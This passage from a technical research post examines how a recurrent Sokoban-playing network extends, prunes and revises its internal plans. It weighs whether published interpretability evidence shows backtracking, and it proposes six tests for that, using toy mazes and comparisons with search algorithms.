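where $k$ is the scaling factor. This is about 0.06 for the original weights and 0.5 for $k=1.2$, so a loop dies out in both cases. For $k=1.4$ it is about 3.2, so the loop keeps itself going even without a box or target to feed it. With other invented weights the threshold would be different, but the trade-off remains. A path needs strong weights to cover a long distance, and if they are too strong, the network can't get rid of a path that leads nowhere.

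The scaling experiment supports the claim that weak recurrent weights limit plan length. It gives weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because it scaled every kernel that reads a hidden state, including those that stop paths and make directions compete. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. Even when the weights are multiplied by 1.2, the activation fades again on much larger boards.

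### Extension only adds squares

Extension alone can't revise a plan. Under the corridor rule, if the board doesn't change and the activations start at 0, the first convolution can only leave a square at 0 or raise it. If no square falls in one convolution, every neighbour contributes at least as much to the next, so no square can fall then either. By induction, the activations never fall.

When a path runs into a wall, the stopping signal keeps the wall square at 0, but every square leading up to it stays active, so the dead end remains on the map. Meanwhile, the turn kernels may have started another branch further back, and that branch may reach the target. The network would then have found a working route after an unsuccessful one by extending both, without removing the failed path or returning to an earlier choice.

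The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that negative results become 0 and that directions don't compete. In the real network, negative activation can spread back along a path and a strong direction can suppress a weaker one, so squares can leave the plan after joining it.

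## How does a failed path get removed from the plan?

The encoder routinely erases moves from the plan once the agent has made them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe two other mechanisms, which can remove moves that the agent never made. In *competition*, the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others. In the *wall signal*, an obstacle creates negative activation, which the extension kernels carry back along the path. Only the wall signal responds to a path failing, although the main example of it also relies on competition.

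### Two good routes, one winner

To study the competition between paths, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level where a box has two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. They number steps and ticks from zero, with three ticks per step. At step 0 tick 1, both routes are visible, and the down channel L1H17 and the right channel L1H13 have similar activations on the box's square. Four ticks later, at step 1 tick 2, the down channel has won on that square, and the right-then-down route fades during steps 1 and 2.

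The kernels that connect the short-term box channels cause this. On average, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other directions at the same square, and a sigmoid gate then pushes the result towards on or off. Down strengthens itself slightly more than right does, which breaks the tie even though nothing on the board makes down the better choice.

A toy version with invented weights shows how a tiny difference grows. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations for down and right at one square, both kept between 0 and 1:

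$$d_{\text{new}} = 1.55\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 1.5\,r - 0.5\,d$$

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Without the two subtracted terms, both directions would reach 1 after two updates and stay there. Taufeeque and colleagues did the equivalent in the real network by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. They show this on only one level, but the result is easy to interpret because setting a weight to zero removes an influence without adding a new one.

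The pattern of mutual inhibition appears in the weights by 19 million training steps, about 1% of the full run. The benefit from thinking steps also appears early in training, which is consistent with a link between the two. But the network was also learning nearly everything else in that period.

Neighbouring columns also compete somewhat. The kernel that copies downward box pushes into the agent-down channel L1H18 has weights of the opposite sign in its two lower corners. Taufeeque and colleagues say these weights help the agent settle on one path when a box could go down several parallel ones.

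### Losing without failing

The competition removes good routes as readily as bad ones. In the test described earlier, it erased the 7-square route in favor of the 13-square one, even though the shorter route worked and was better. A path's removal therefore doesn't show that the network detected a flaw in it.

A suppressed direction may also still exist elsewhere in the network, so a path that fades from one channel isn't necessarily lost. Long-term channels don't take part in the competition, and the tentative, informal notes that Taufeeque and colleagues published on each channel suggest that rejected routes can survive. L1H9 seems to contain alternative paths, and removing it makes solutions slightly longer on some levels. L1H25 seems to mark all possible paths to the targets.

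### How a wall weakens the path behind it

In the corridor example, the stopping signal only held a square's value at zero, which left the path behind it intact. The path gets shorter only if the value at the obstacle's square goes below zero.

The output gate $o$ can flip the sign of a channel's activation because it can be negative and it multiplies $\tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$ in the simplified update. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in L2H9, a long-term box-right channel, $o$ becomes strongly negative on wall squares that a path has run into. Suppose $\mu$ is 0 and the arriving path makes $i \odot j$ equal to 0.8. The channel's activation is then $0.9 \times \tanh(0.8)$, or about 0.6, on a floor square with $o = 0.9$, and about −0.6 on a wall square with $o = -0.9$.

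In this idealised version, if no path reaches a wall, $i \odot j$ is 0 and so is the result, regardless of the gate. If a path does reach the wall, a stronger path produces a more negative value. The real $\mu$ needn't be zero, so the network may not follow this pattern exactly. In the original DRC, the output gate can't flip signs, so a wall would have to make the activation negative some other way.

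No separate circuit has to carry the negative value back. The extension kernels have positive weights, so they pass on whatever sign they receive: a positive neighbour extends the path and a negative one weakens it. When a path growing forward from a box hits a wall, the backward kernel brings the negative value back towards the box. When a path growing backward from a target hits a wall, the forward kernel brings it back towards the target. (Negative marks also spread back from dead ends in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier FAR.AI project, which raises the question of whether a simpler description would do for Sokoban.)

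The signal doesn't have to erase the failed branch completely. In the earlier toy example, going straight gave the next square 0.9 and turning gave it 0.6, so a reduction of more than 0.3 would be enough to reverse the preference. If the wall square is at −1 and the signal passes one corner on its way back, its value after $n$ squares is

$$-0.6 \times 0.9^{\,n-1}.$$

This is −0.32 after seven squares and −0.29 after eight. With these weights, the network could remove a dead end of up to seven squares from its plan but would keep a longer one. The real limit will be different, but any signal that weakens as it travels should have a limit.

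### A dead end on a 20×20 board

Taufeeque and colleagues follow one failed path through the network, on a large board that they call the backtrack level. The path grows backward from the target and passes three marked places, D1, D2 and D3. This drawing is a simplified version of that part of the level, with the digits 1 to 3 for D1 to D3:

```
 how the chain grows      the pushes it stands for

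      ########                 ########
      3<<<<2 #                 #RRRRD #
      #####^ #                 #####D #
      <<<<<1 #                 RRRRRD #
      #####^ #                 #####D #
      #####. #                 #####. #
      ########                 ########
```

The chain starts with the last push and works backward, so it grows in the opposite direction to the box's movement. A box on the square just above the target needs a push down, so that square gets an activation for "down". The square above it also gets "down", and the chain continues upward. Similarly, a chain that grows to the left represents a box moving right.

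At D1 the chain can continue up, using the box-down channels, or turn left, using the box-right channels. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so it continues up. At D2 it meets a wall and turns into box-right, and L2H9 extends it until it reaches another wall at D3. The value at D3 becomes strongly negative, and the forward kernel of L2H9 carries it back towards D2. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this weakens box-down at D1, which lets the box-right branch there become active. The new branch then grows until it meets the path coming from the box, completing the route.

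When they write that the chain "turns right" at D2, they probably mean the direction of the pushes, though the wording seems to contradict this drawing. A backward chain of rightward pushes grows to the left. A forward kernel in a box-right channel carries signals to the right, so if it takes the negative value from D3 to D2, D3 must be to the left of D2.

The published pictures come from three moments:

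| Time | Tick, counted from 0 | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 tick 0 | 3 | paths growing from the box and from the target |
| Step 5 tick 1 | 16 | the branch that ends at D3, with a strongly negative output gate there |
| Step 9 tick 1 | 28 | the correct route |

(The paper calls the last moment T28, and the conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues label it step 9 tick 1. The two agree, since 9 × 3 + 1 = 28.)

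So the network replaced the failed branch at some point in the 12 ticks between the second and third moments. There is no picture from inside that interval, and the order in which the squares faded comes only from the written description. The pictures from steps 5 and 9 show only the box-right channel L2H9 and its gates. They don't show the weakening of box-down at D1, which the whole explanation depends on.

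The agent was probably moving during these steps, though Taufeeque and colleagues don't say. Their agent has no action for standing still, they mention no thinking steps, and they describe the agent as halfway through a 40×40 version of the level at step 100. If it was moving, the network received a new image every three ticks, and those images could have contributed to the change of plan.

It is also unclear how the two branches compete at D1. The competition is supposed to act only between short-term channels, but L2H9 is long-term. A box also leaves D1 downwards whichever way it arrives. The branches differ on the squares before D1, where one needs a "down" on the square above and the other needs a "right" on the square to the left. Competition between directions at a single square wouldn't act directly between these two moves. The real kernels cover 3×3 squares and the short-term channels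 influence the long-term ones, so there may well be an indirect route, but nobody has traced it.

### Turning the wall positive

To test whether the negative values at the wall cause the change of plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the values on wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.6 would become +0.6. At step 9 tick 1, the plan then ran to the right, through the wall, and the correct route didn't form. They conclude that negative activation at obstacles lets the network discard failed paths.

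The result shows that the activations on those few squares matter, but flipping their sign replaces the inhibition with excitation of the same size. In a box-right channel, a positive value on a wall square means that a box will move right from there. The flip therefore in effect wrote a piece of path into the wall, and the extension kernels would be expected to build on it.

The usual way to separate these effects is to set the values to zero. Suppose that a planned square has an activation of 0.7 and its neighbour, a wall, is at −0.6. At the next update, the planned square receives 0.9 times the wall's value plus some support from other squares:

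| Value on the wall square | Total with support of 0.3 | Total with support of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (unchanged) | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| +0.6 (sign flipped) | 0.84 | 1.34 |

With a support of 0.8, the wall's negative value is what weakens the path, since the square stays active when the wall is neutral. With a support of 0.3, the path would lose more than half its activation even next to a neutral wall, because the support is too weak to sustain it. Flipping the sign preserves the path in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Taufeeque and colleagues report no test that sets the wall squares to zero, though they did set weights to zero when they studied the competition.

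### The same change on 512 levels

Taufeeque and colleagues also searched 512 levels for similar events. They selected moments when the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in a single step, after a neighbouring square had been negative in the path channel. They then made the neighbour's activation positive, again by taking its absolute value. They counted the intervention as a success if the planned square no longer weakened.

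| Channels | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% | ±5.0 points |
| Short-term | 48.9% | ±3.3 points |

The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but it can be estimated from the intervals. If the cases were independent and the researchers used the standard formula, there were about 195 long-term cases and 880 short-term ones. The success rate across all cases would then be about 55%, much closer to the lower figure.

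They explain the difference by suggesting that long-term channels hold plans for the more distant future, which the wall signal prunes. In short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions and from rules of thumb that prevent deadlocks. They expect that filtering out those cases would raise the 48.9%, which is plausible, but they didn't do the filtering.

There are at least two other possible causes. First, squares also fade when the agent has just carried out the planned push. This happens most in the short-term channels, and changing a neighbour's sign shouldn't prevent it. Taufeeque and colleagues don't mention excluding these cases. Second, some channels mark a path with negative activation, including at least five of the 13 short-term box channels, such as L1H17. In those channels a negative neighbour is part of the plan, so making it positive would damage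 the path. Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe a correction for this.

Even the 85.1% result supports only part of the process described for the backtrack level. It is evidence that changing a negative square can stop the square next to it from weakening, though the same uncertainty about added excitation applies. The selection rule doesn't require the negative square to be a wall or the path to be a dead end. The test ends after one square and one step, so it doesn't show whether the weakening travelled back to a junction or whether another branch took over. Every selected case already had a negative neighbour, so the test doesn't show how often fading paths have one.

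### Revisions with no wall in the way

Bush and colleagues studied plan revision in their own agent by decoding its planned box pushes at each tick. They give five examples, all in hand-made levels, in which the network replaces a short but unworkable route with a longer one.

In one example, the agent first plans to push the upper-left box down through a corridor to the central target. The box would fit, but it would block the corridor, so the agent could no longer get to the left of the box to push it along, or reach another box and target further down. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another example, the shortest route needs a push to the left that the agent can't get into position to make. That route is in the plan after the first tick and gone after the second.

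In the second example, both ticks belong to the same step, so the agent hadn't moved and the network had received no new image. The revision must therefore have come from the network's own computation, a conclusion the backtrack level doesn't support with the same certainty.

But the wall signal doesn't obviously explain these revisions. At D3, the box's path runs into a wall. Here the box's path is clear, and the problem is where the agent would have to stand. Something in the network must weaken the box's path in response, but the published analysis of the weights doesn't identify it.

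The same gap exists for another five examples, in which the network first plans to push two boxes to the same target. In one level, during the first three ticks, the network plans to push both the lower-left and upper-left boxes to the leftmost target, which is the only one the upper-left box can reach. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, it redirects the lower-left box's path to a target at the top right. In a second level, the network stops planning to push one box to the shared target on the fourth tick, again leaving that target for a box that can't reach any other. In a third, the network drops a box's path to the lower right and links the box to a path segment it had already built from the top-left target.

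In these levels, each box's path works by itself, but the paths conflict with each other. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the FAR.AI network handles each box separately, which makes this kind of revision harder to explain. Two paths that reach a target from different sides don't have to share a square before it, so the competition between directions wouldn't necessarily detect the conflict. Bush and colleagues' agent is a different network and may have mechanisms that the FAR.AI network lacks.

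Bush and colleagues describe the agent as "realizing" that a route is infeasible, but the pictures show only that the arrows change. An arrow can vanish because its activation dropped a little, and the network may still represent the old route. Each picture also comes from a single layer, and in other examples one layer contains a complete plan while another contains a plan with mistakes at the same moment.

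### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the board during play. After the first step, they added a wall that blocked the obvious route for a box. In all five examples, the plan changed to a route around the new wall. In one example, the box had needed only to go straight down to its target, and the new plan was to move it right, down, left and then up.

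These cases are most like the backtrack level, because an obstacle lies directly in the path of a box. The wall signal would explain why the old route disappears. The new wall would make its square negative, the extension kernels would spread this along the route in both directions, and a weaker alternative could then replace it. Nobody has checked the activations in these levels to see whether this happens. The encoder also responds directly to the new image, up to about four squares away in FAR.AI's network, so some of the old route could fade without any signal travelling along it.

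The opposite change, removing a wall to open up a better route, worked less well. When Bush and colleagues tried it, the plan switched to the better route in three of five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives.

FAR.AI's findings offer a more specific version of this idea. A finished route keeps suppressing other directions, and removing a wall elsewhere doesn't weaken it, so the new route would have to grow despite that suppression. Adding a wall across the finished route weakens it directly. On this account, a network should be better at giving up a route that has become impossible than one that has become second best.

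Five examples of each kind are too few to confirm this, and a split of five to three could easily occur by chance. The timing is a small further hint. In the three levels where the plan switched, the wall disappeared after the first step twice and after the second step once. In the other two, it disappeared after the second and third steps, when the old route had had longer to become established.

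## What would count as backtracking inside a network?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the removal of failed paths "a form of backtracking", but they don't define the term. In computer science, backtracking is a specific search method, and a network could remove a bad route in several other ways.

### Backtracking in textbooks

The usual example is the n-queens puzzle, in which you place n chess queens on an n×n board so that none attacks another. *Backtracking*, a chapter from a University of Illinois algorithms text, describes a method that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss set out in a letter in 1850. You place one queen per row, starting at the top, and try the squares of each row from left to right. On a 4×4 board it goes like this, with each number giving the column of the queen in that row:

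| Queens so far | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 1 | columns 1 and 2 of the second row are under attack, so try column 3 |
| 1, 3 | no safe square in the third row, so move the second queen |
| 1, 4 | the only safe square in the third row is column 2 |
| 1, 4, 2 | no safe square in the fourth row, and no untried options in the third or second, so move the first queen |
| 2 | each later row now has just one safe square |
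| 2, 4, 1, 3 | solved |

Every row is a *choice point*, and the queens on the board are a partial solution. When the next row has no safe square, the partial solution has failed. The search then returns to the most recent row with an untried option and continues from there. The queens above that row stay where they are because they may still be part of a full solution.

The Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures, published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the same idea in general terms: if a choice proves wrong, the computation restarts at the point of choice and tries another. Both sources describe backtracking as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before starting the next. According to the *Handbook of Constraint Programming*, backtracking algorithms work on only one solution at a time and therefore need relatively little memory. They store the current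 path and the options already tried, but not every partial solution they have built.

The Illinois chapter also applies "backtracking" to game-playing programs that examine the options at a choice point to find a winning move. The handbook covers *backjumping*, which skips back over several choices at once instead of returning to the most recent one, and *nogood recording*, which stores failed combinations so that the search won't repeat them.

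### Definitions for networks

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. The first half of their test for a causally represented plan, that a simple model can read it from the network, has the formal version

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t,$$

where $z_t$ is the network's state now, $s_k$ is the state of the game at a later step $k$, $a_k$ is the action the agent takes then, and $m$ is a simple model such as a linear probe. Because $m$ receives $s_k$, the network doesn't need to store its moves in order. A map with an arrow on each square is enough, since the agent's later position determines which arrow applies.

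Taufeeque and colleagues define search as a choice between several evaluated plans, and backtracking doesn't fit this definition neatly. It generates many partial plans, but one after another, and it may evaluate them only as "failed" or "not failed yet". It can stop at the first plan that works without comparing it with any other. So their finding no sign of two plans competing on value at the same time is evidence against some kinds of search, but hardly against backtracking.

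Bush and colleagues define planning. An agent plans if it

- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require a planning agent to consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because it would rule out every model-free agent by definition. They argue that their definition of planning is otherwise close to those used in classical AI, where planning means searching for actions that reach a goal, and in neuroscience, where it means choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

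They count signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. Improvement in a single plan can be enough, whereas the FAR.AI definition of search requires a choice between plans. The two groups may therefore have reached different conclusions about evaluation partly because they used different definitions, as well as different networks.

In an appendix to the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm:

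| Component | In a maze |
|---|---|
| A representation of states | where you are |
| A transition model | which squares you can reach from there |
| A heuristic for what to expand next | which path to extend |
| A value function for the final choice | which finished route to take |

Whether an algorithm backtracks depends mostly on the heuristic. A backtracking algorithm keeps extending its newest path until it gets stuck. The A* algorithm, which FAR.AI compared with thinking time, has all four components but switches between paths, so it doesn't backtrack in the textbook sense.

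None of these definitions describes what backtracking would look like in a network's activations, and there seems to be no agreed standard for identifying it there. A small maze helps to work out what such a standard would need.

### One maze, four methods

```
######
#SJab#
##c###
##dG##
######
```

S is the start, G is the goal and J is a junction. Squares a and b form a dead end, so the only direct route is S, J, c, d, G.

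*Depth-first backtracking* extends one path by one square per round. Here it tries going right first and down second, so it starts with the dead end. When it gets stuck, it removes one square per round until it reaches a junction with an untried exit.

*Breadth-first search* extends all paths at once. Each round, it marks every unmarked neighbour of the squares it marked in the previous round and records which square led to each one. When it reaches G, it follows these records back to S. This last stage is sometimes called a backtrace, but it only reads out the finished route and doesn't undo anything.

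*Dead-end filling* starts with the whole maze and builds no path. Each round, it fills in every open square, other than S and G, that has only one open neighbour. Filling b turns a into a dead end, so a is filled in the next round. J still has two open neighbours, S and c, so the filling stops and only the route remains. In a maze with loops, several routes can remain, because no square on a loop is a dead end.

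*Value iteration* computes how much future reward the agent can expect from each square. It repeatedly updates every square $s$ by

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_{a}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,V_{\text{old}}(s')\,\big],$$

where $a$ is a possible move, $r(s,a)$ is its immediate reward and $s'$ is the square it leads to. Suppose that entering G earns 1 and ends the game, other moves earn nothing, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and all values start at 0. Square d gets the value 1 in the first round, c gets 0.9 in the second, and J gets 0.81 in the third. The agent then finds the route by always making the move that gives the maximum.

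Value iteration belongs in this comparison because Taufeeque and colleagues liken the path channels to a *Q function*, which gives the value of each move in each state. They make this comparison because activation spreads along paths from targets and obstacles, much as value does.

This is the state of each method after each round:

| Round | Backtracking: current path | Breadth-first: squares reached | Filling: squares still open | Value iteration: squares above 0 |
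|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | S J a b c d G | none |
| 1 | S J | S J | S J a c d G | d |
| 2 | S J a | S J a c | S J c d G | c d |
| 3 | S J a b | S J a b c d | finished | J c d |
| 4 | S J a | S J a b c d G | | S J a c d |
| 5 | S J | finished | | S J a b c d |
| 6 | S J c | | | finished |
| 7 | S J c d | | | |
| 8 | S J c d G | | | |

All four methods find the same route. Backtracking takes the most rounds, but it changes only one square per round, while the other three can update the whole board at once.

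Only backtracking and dead-end filling remove any squares, and both remove b first, then a, and stop at J. In the D1–D3 case, the wall signal is also supposed to shorten the failed branch this way. A picture of a branch shrinking back from a dead end is therefore not enough to tell backtracking from filling.

### Which observations tell them apart?

| Methods | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Backtracking or breadth-first search | Breadth-first search reaches a and c in the same round. Backtracking never has both in its path. |
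| Backtracking or filling | In backtracking, c and d are inactive until a has gone. In filling, they are open from the start. |
| Backtracking or value iteration | Backtracking removes a and b after adding them. In value iteration, they gain value late and keep it. |
| Breadth-first search or filling | Breadth-first search adds squares outward from S. Filling removes them, starting at b. |
| Breadth-first search or value iteration | Breadth-first search spreads from S, and value iteration from next to G. |
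| Filling or value iteration | Filling starts at the dead end and removes squares. Value iteration starts next to G and adds them. |

Two of these rows depend on how the methods are set up. A breadth-first search that starts at G reaches the squares in the same order as value iteration. This matters for DRC, whose paths also grow from the targets. You could tell the two methods apart by adding a penalty for entering one square, which would change the values in value iteration but not the order in which a plain breadth-first search spreads.

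The starting values matter even more. A Sokoban player can't pull a box back out of a corridor, so suppose that moves in the maze are also one-way, away from S. Suppose too that every square except G starts with a value of 1, so all routes look promising at first. Square b has no onward move, so its value falls to 0 in the first round. The value of a falls to 0 in the second, and c then becomes a better move from J than a.

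This is ordinary value iteration, although it looks very much like a path withdrawing from a dead end to a junction. The value of c is 0.9 from the first round onwards, whatever happens at a. If you held a's value at 1, the wrong branch would rank higher at J, but c's value wouldn't change. In backtracking, keeping a in the path would stop the search from ever reaching c. So an experimenter can tell the two apart by interfering with the failed branch and checking whether that affects the alternative.

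Final routes are much weaker evidence. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that one network's outputs matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, yet the network failed on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve.

### Six tests for an internal backtrack

The tests proposed below combine the textbook definition of backtracking with the two groups' requirements for plans and evaluation. Other researchers could reasonably choose different criteria.

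| Test | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Held path | The network holds a partial path that affects behaviour. |
| 2. Own failure | The path's failure triggers the change, without a new observation. |
| 3. Retreat | The path disappears from its failed end back to a junction, while the part before the junction stays. |
| 4. Replacement | An alternative grows because the failed branch has gone. |
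| 5. Lasting rejection | The failed branch doesn't come back. |
| 6. Importance | These revisions affect success on ordinary levels, compared with matched controls. |

A network that passes tests 1 to 4 backtracks in a loose sense. The strict sense also requires the rejection to last and the network to follow one branch at a time. How much backtracking matters is a separate question, because a network could backtrack well without solving many more levels as a result.

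The edits to probes and path channels show that the agent's plan generally affects its moves. Separate evidence is needed to show that the agent held a particular branch before dropping it, because the branch might be a faint trace that would never have influenced the agent. Researchers could strengthen the branch slightly just before it fades and check whether the agent later follows it.

In backtracking, the network drops a branch because that branch failed. Thinking steps are the simplest way to rule out new observations as the cause, and they also leave the encoder no completed moves to erase. But a branch can also fade because a competing one is stronger. To check for this, researchers could change the level so that the dead end opens onto a valid route, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the branch still disappears, its failure probably wasn't the cause.

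In the maze, **retreat** requires b to disappear before a, and the path from S to J to remain. "Before the junction" refers to the order in which the network built the path, so when a path grows backward from a target, the part that should remain contains the last pushes the agent will make. The retreat may go past the nearest junction, as in backjumping, as long as some of the path remains.

Backtracking is hard to see in DRC(3,3) because signals can cross up to three squares per tick, so a short dead end could vanish between two readings. Researchers would need long dead ends, or readings after every layer. They should also track the activations, not just the decoded arrows.

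Testing for replacement takes two interventions. If researchers stop the failed branch from weakening, the alternative shouldn't grow. If they erase the branch early, the alternative should grow sooner. The second intervention helps check the first, which might block the alternative merely by disturbing the network. To limit that disturbance, it would be better to set the negative activations at the wall to zero than to make them positive.

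Of the four methods in the maze, only backtracking passes the first four tests. Breadth-first search never retreats. Dead-end filling removes the right squares without first building a path into them, and the alternative is available from the start. Value iteration can produce a similar retreat if it starts with high values, but the alternative doesn't depend on that retreat.

**Lasting rejection.** A textbook program records the options it has tried, since otherwise it could enter the same dead end forever. A network might not need a separate record, because the wall is still there and can keep suppressing the branch, and that should be enough to meet this criterion. One could test this by running many more ticks after the revision, strengthening the failed branch slightly, and seeing whether it grows back.

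The one-at-a-time requirement is much harder for a network like DRC to meet, because a convolution updates every square at once. The requirement should apply only to branches that compete at the same junction. While the network extends one branch, it may work on other boxes, and the alternative branch may even be faintly active. But if the network extends both branches while they are still viable and later drops one, the process is closer to breadth-first search with pruning.

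A network could backtrack on a level that researchers built to show it but almost never in normal play. To measure how much backtracking matters, researchers would have to disable the plan revisions on a random sample of levels and compare the solve rate with that of the intact network.

They would also need a control that disturbs the network equally strongly somewhere else, for example at an equal number of wall squares that no path has run into. Otherwise a lower solve rate might only show that the network is easy to disrupt. Random edits can have surprisingly large effects, as the untrained probes did in Bush and colleagues' agent-shortcut levels. Counting how often the revisions occur would also help, because a mechanism that rarely operates can't account for many of the levels that the agent solves.

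## Does the pruning pass that test, or is there a simpler explanation?

The pruning evidence partly passes four of the six tests and fully passes none. Most of this evidence comes from the 20×20 backtrack level, where a path growing backward from the target hits a wall at D3 and the network then switches to another branch at D1.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held path | Partly met | Edits to path channels steer the agent, but nobody has shown that it would have followed the branch to D3. |
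| 2. Own failure | Partly met | The path turns negative where it hits the wall, but the network was probably receiving new images too. |
| 3. Retreat | Partly met | The branch goes and the path from the target to D1 stays, but no published picture shows the order in which squares fade. |
| 4. Replacement | Partly met | Making the wall squares positive stops the correct route from forming, perhaps only by strengthening the wrong one. |
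| 5. Lasting rejection | Untested | Nobody has strengthened the failed branch afterwards to see whether it grows back. |
| 6. Importance | Untested | Nobody has disabled pruning on ordinary levels and counted the failures. |

The backtrack level is awkward for testing whether the agent holds a path, because the branch to D3 contains some of the last pushes before the target, and the agent wouldn't act on it until many moves later. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the wall squares positive, they reported what happened to the plan but not where the agent went. Continuing that run to the end would show whether the agent tries to follow the wrong branch.

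The best evidence that the path's own failure triggers the change comes from the output gate, which seems to make a wall square strongly negative only when a path runs into it. Bush and colleagues' example of a plan that changes within a single step more clearly rules out new images as the cause, but it comes from a different network, and the box in that example had no wall in its way.

The evidence for retreat comes from the weights and from single squares on the 512 levels, so it doesn't show a whole branch shrinking in order from D3 to D1.

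According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the extension kernels had activated both "down" and its eventual replacement, "right", at D1 from the beginning, with "down" far ahead. The strict definition of backtracking allows a faintly active alternative, but they don't report the two activation values, so it isn't clear how faint "right" was.

The agent solves the 20×20 level, which is a small hint that the rejection lasts. If the failed branch came back, it didn't stay long enough to keep the agent from solving the level. The network can also lose the ability to drop a path. When the researchers multiplied its recurrent weights by 1.4 on the 40×40 version, the plan got stuck in a loop.

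The test on 512 levels doesn't bear on importance, because it doesn't show how many levels the agent would lose without pruning.

The hypothesis that the pruning is "a form of backtracking" is reasonable in the loose sense, which covers tests 1 to 4, but nobody has shown backtracking in the strict sense.

### Extension, thinking time and pacing

The six tests apply only to pruning. The evidence for the agent's other behaviours is generally stronger:

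| Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Extension | Well supported: the weights extend paths from both ends, and four other trained copies have similar kernels. |
| Gains from thinking time | Well supported as an effect of extra computation, but they don't show backtracking. |
| Pacing | Partly supported: a pause can replace most cycles, but wavering between routes may cause some of them. |

### A network that fills in dead ends

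Dead-end filling is an obvious rival explanation, partly because FAR.AI had already found something like it in another network. In February 2023, a researcher there trained a recurrent convolutional network to solve 9×9 mazes and then ran it on a 33×33 maze. The researcher was looking for a network that plans, and the project led to the work on Sokoban.

Training was supervised. The network received an image of a maze and had to paint the path from start to goal white and everything else black. It ran for a random number of iterations before the training code scored its answer, so it had a reason to find the path quickly. For each square, the researcher subtracted the network's score for black from its score for white, and plotted the result over 40 iterations. The pictures suggested this procedure:

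- Mark the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative.
- Spread the marks along the corridors.
- At a junction, wait until only one exit is unmarked. If all the marks that have arrived are negative, mark the junction negative. If any of them is positive, mark it positive.

On the small maze from the previous section, S and G start out positive and b starts out negative. In the first round, a becomes negative and d becomes positive. The junction J now has one positive neighbor, one negative neighbor and only c unmarked, so it becomes positive in the second round. Square c also becomes positive in that round, because of d. This completes the route S, J, c, d, G.

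The researcher inferred all this from pictures of one maze, without changing any activations to test it. But another group saw much the same thing in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, where a similar network seems to follow the dead-end filling rule from the previous section.

Knutson and colleagues then tested a network of the same design, DT-Net, on many more mazes. With 3,000 iterations it solved every maze they tried from 9×9 up to 99×99, as long as the maze had no loops and the start was itself a dead end, as in training. When they allowed the start to be anywhere, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also greatly reduced its accuracy, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help. It left the loops in its answer, which is also how dead-end filling fails.

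The 98.8% agreement with dead-end filling therefore doesn't hold for all mazes. Filling always finds the right path in a maze without loops, so DT-Net can have agreed with it at most 72% of the time on the 9×9 mazes with an unrestricted start.

The 2023 procedure may explain this. If the start has two exits and one leads into a three-square dead end, a positive mark enters that corridor from the start while a negative mark spreads from the far end, so the corridor's first square ends up as part of the route. Plain filling can't make this mistake, because it spreads only negative marks. The explanation fits Knutson and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell as the number of exits from the start increased. But if DT-Net followed the procedure exactly, it would fail on nearly every maze of this kind, and it solved some of them.

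Training on mazes with loops made the network harder to understand. When Knutson and colleagues trained new copies on mazes with about 1% of the walls opened at random, accuracy across the whole range of test mazes rose sharply. But the advantage on large mazes shrank as they added more loops, and they couldn't match the new networks' behaviour to any algorithm. In the published 2026 version, they still conclude that such networks only "partially" learn an algorithm.

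They also found that on nearly all mazes of 29×29 and larger, DT-Net's internal state never settled and ended up alternating between two points, even though its answers were right. A failed branch's activation in DRC could likewise keep changing without ever affecting the agent again. To test for lasting rejection, researchers should therefore check whether the branch regains influence, not just whether its activation stops changing.

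### Why Sokoban isn't such a maze

A maze without loops has exactly one route between any two squares. A dead end can't be part of that route unless the start or goal is in it, so filling dead ends removes nothing useful and leaves only that route. Sokoban levels have open floor, where a box can often reach its target in several ways, and filling dead ends would leave all of them in place.

Dead ends are also harder to recognise in Sokoban than in a maze. A person walking through a maze is in a dead end when three sides are blocked. A box is stuck for good in a corner with only two blocked sides, although the agent can walk in and out of that corner. The agent may be able to push a box left from a square but not up, because it has nowhere to stand below the box. A blocked route may open when another box moves.

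Sokoban also has many more possible positions than a maze. On an 8×8 board without inner walls, a maze walker can be in 64 places, while four identical boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways. DRC's hidden state holds 96 numbers per square, so it can't store a separate mark for each arrangement.

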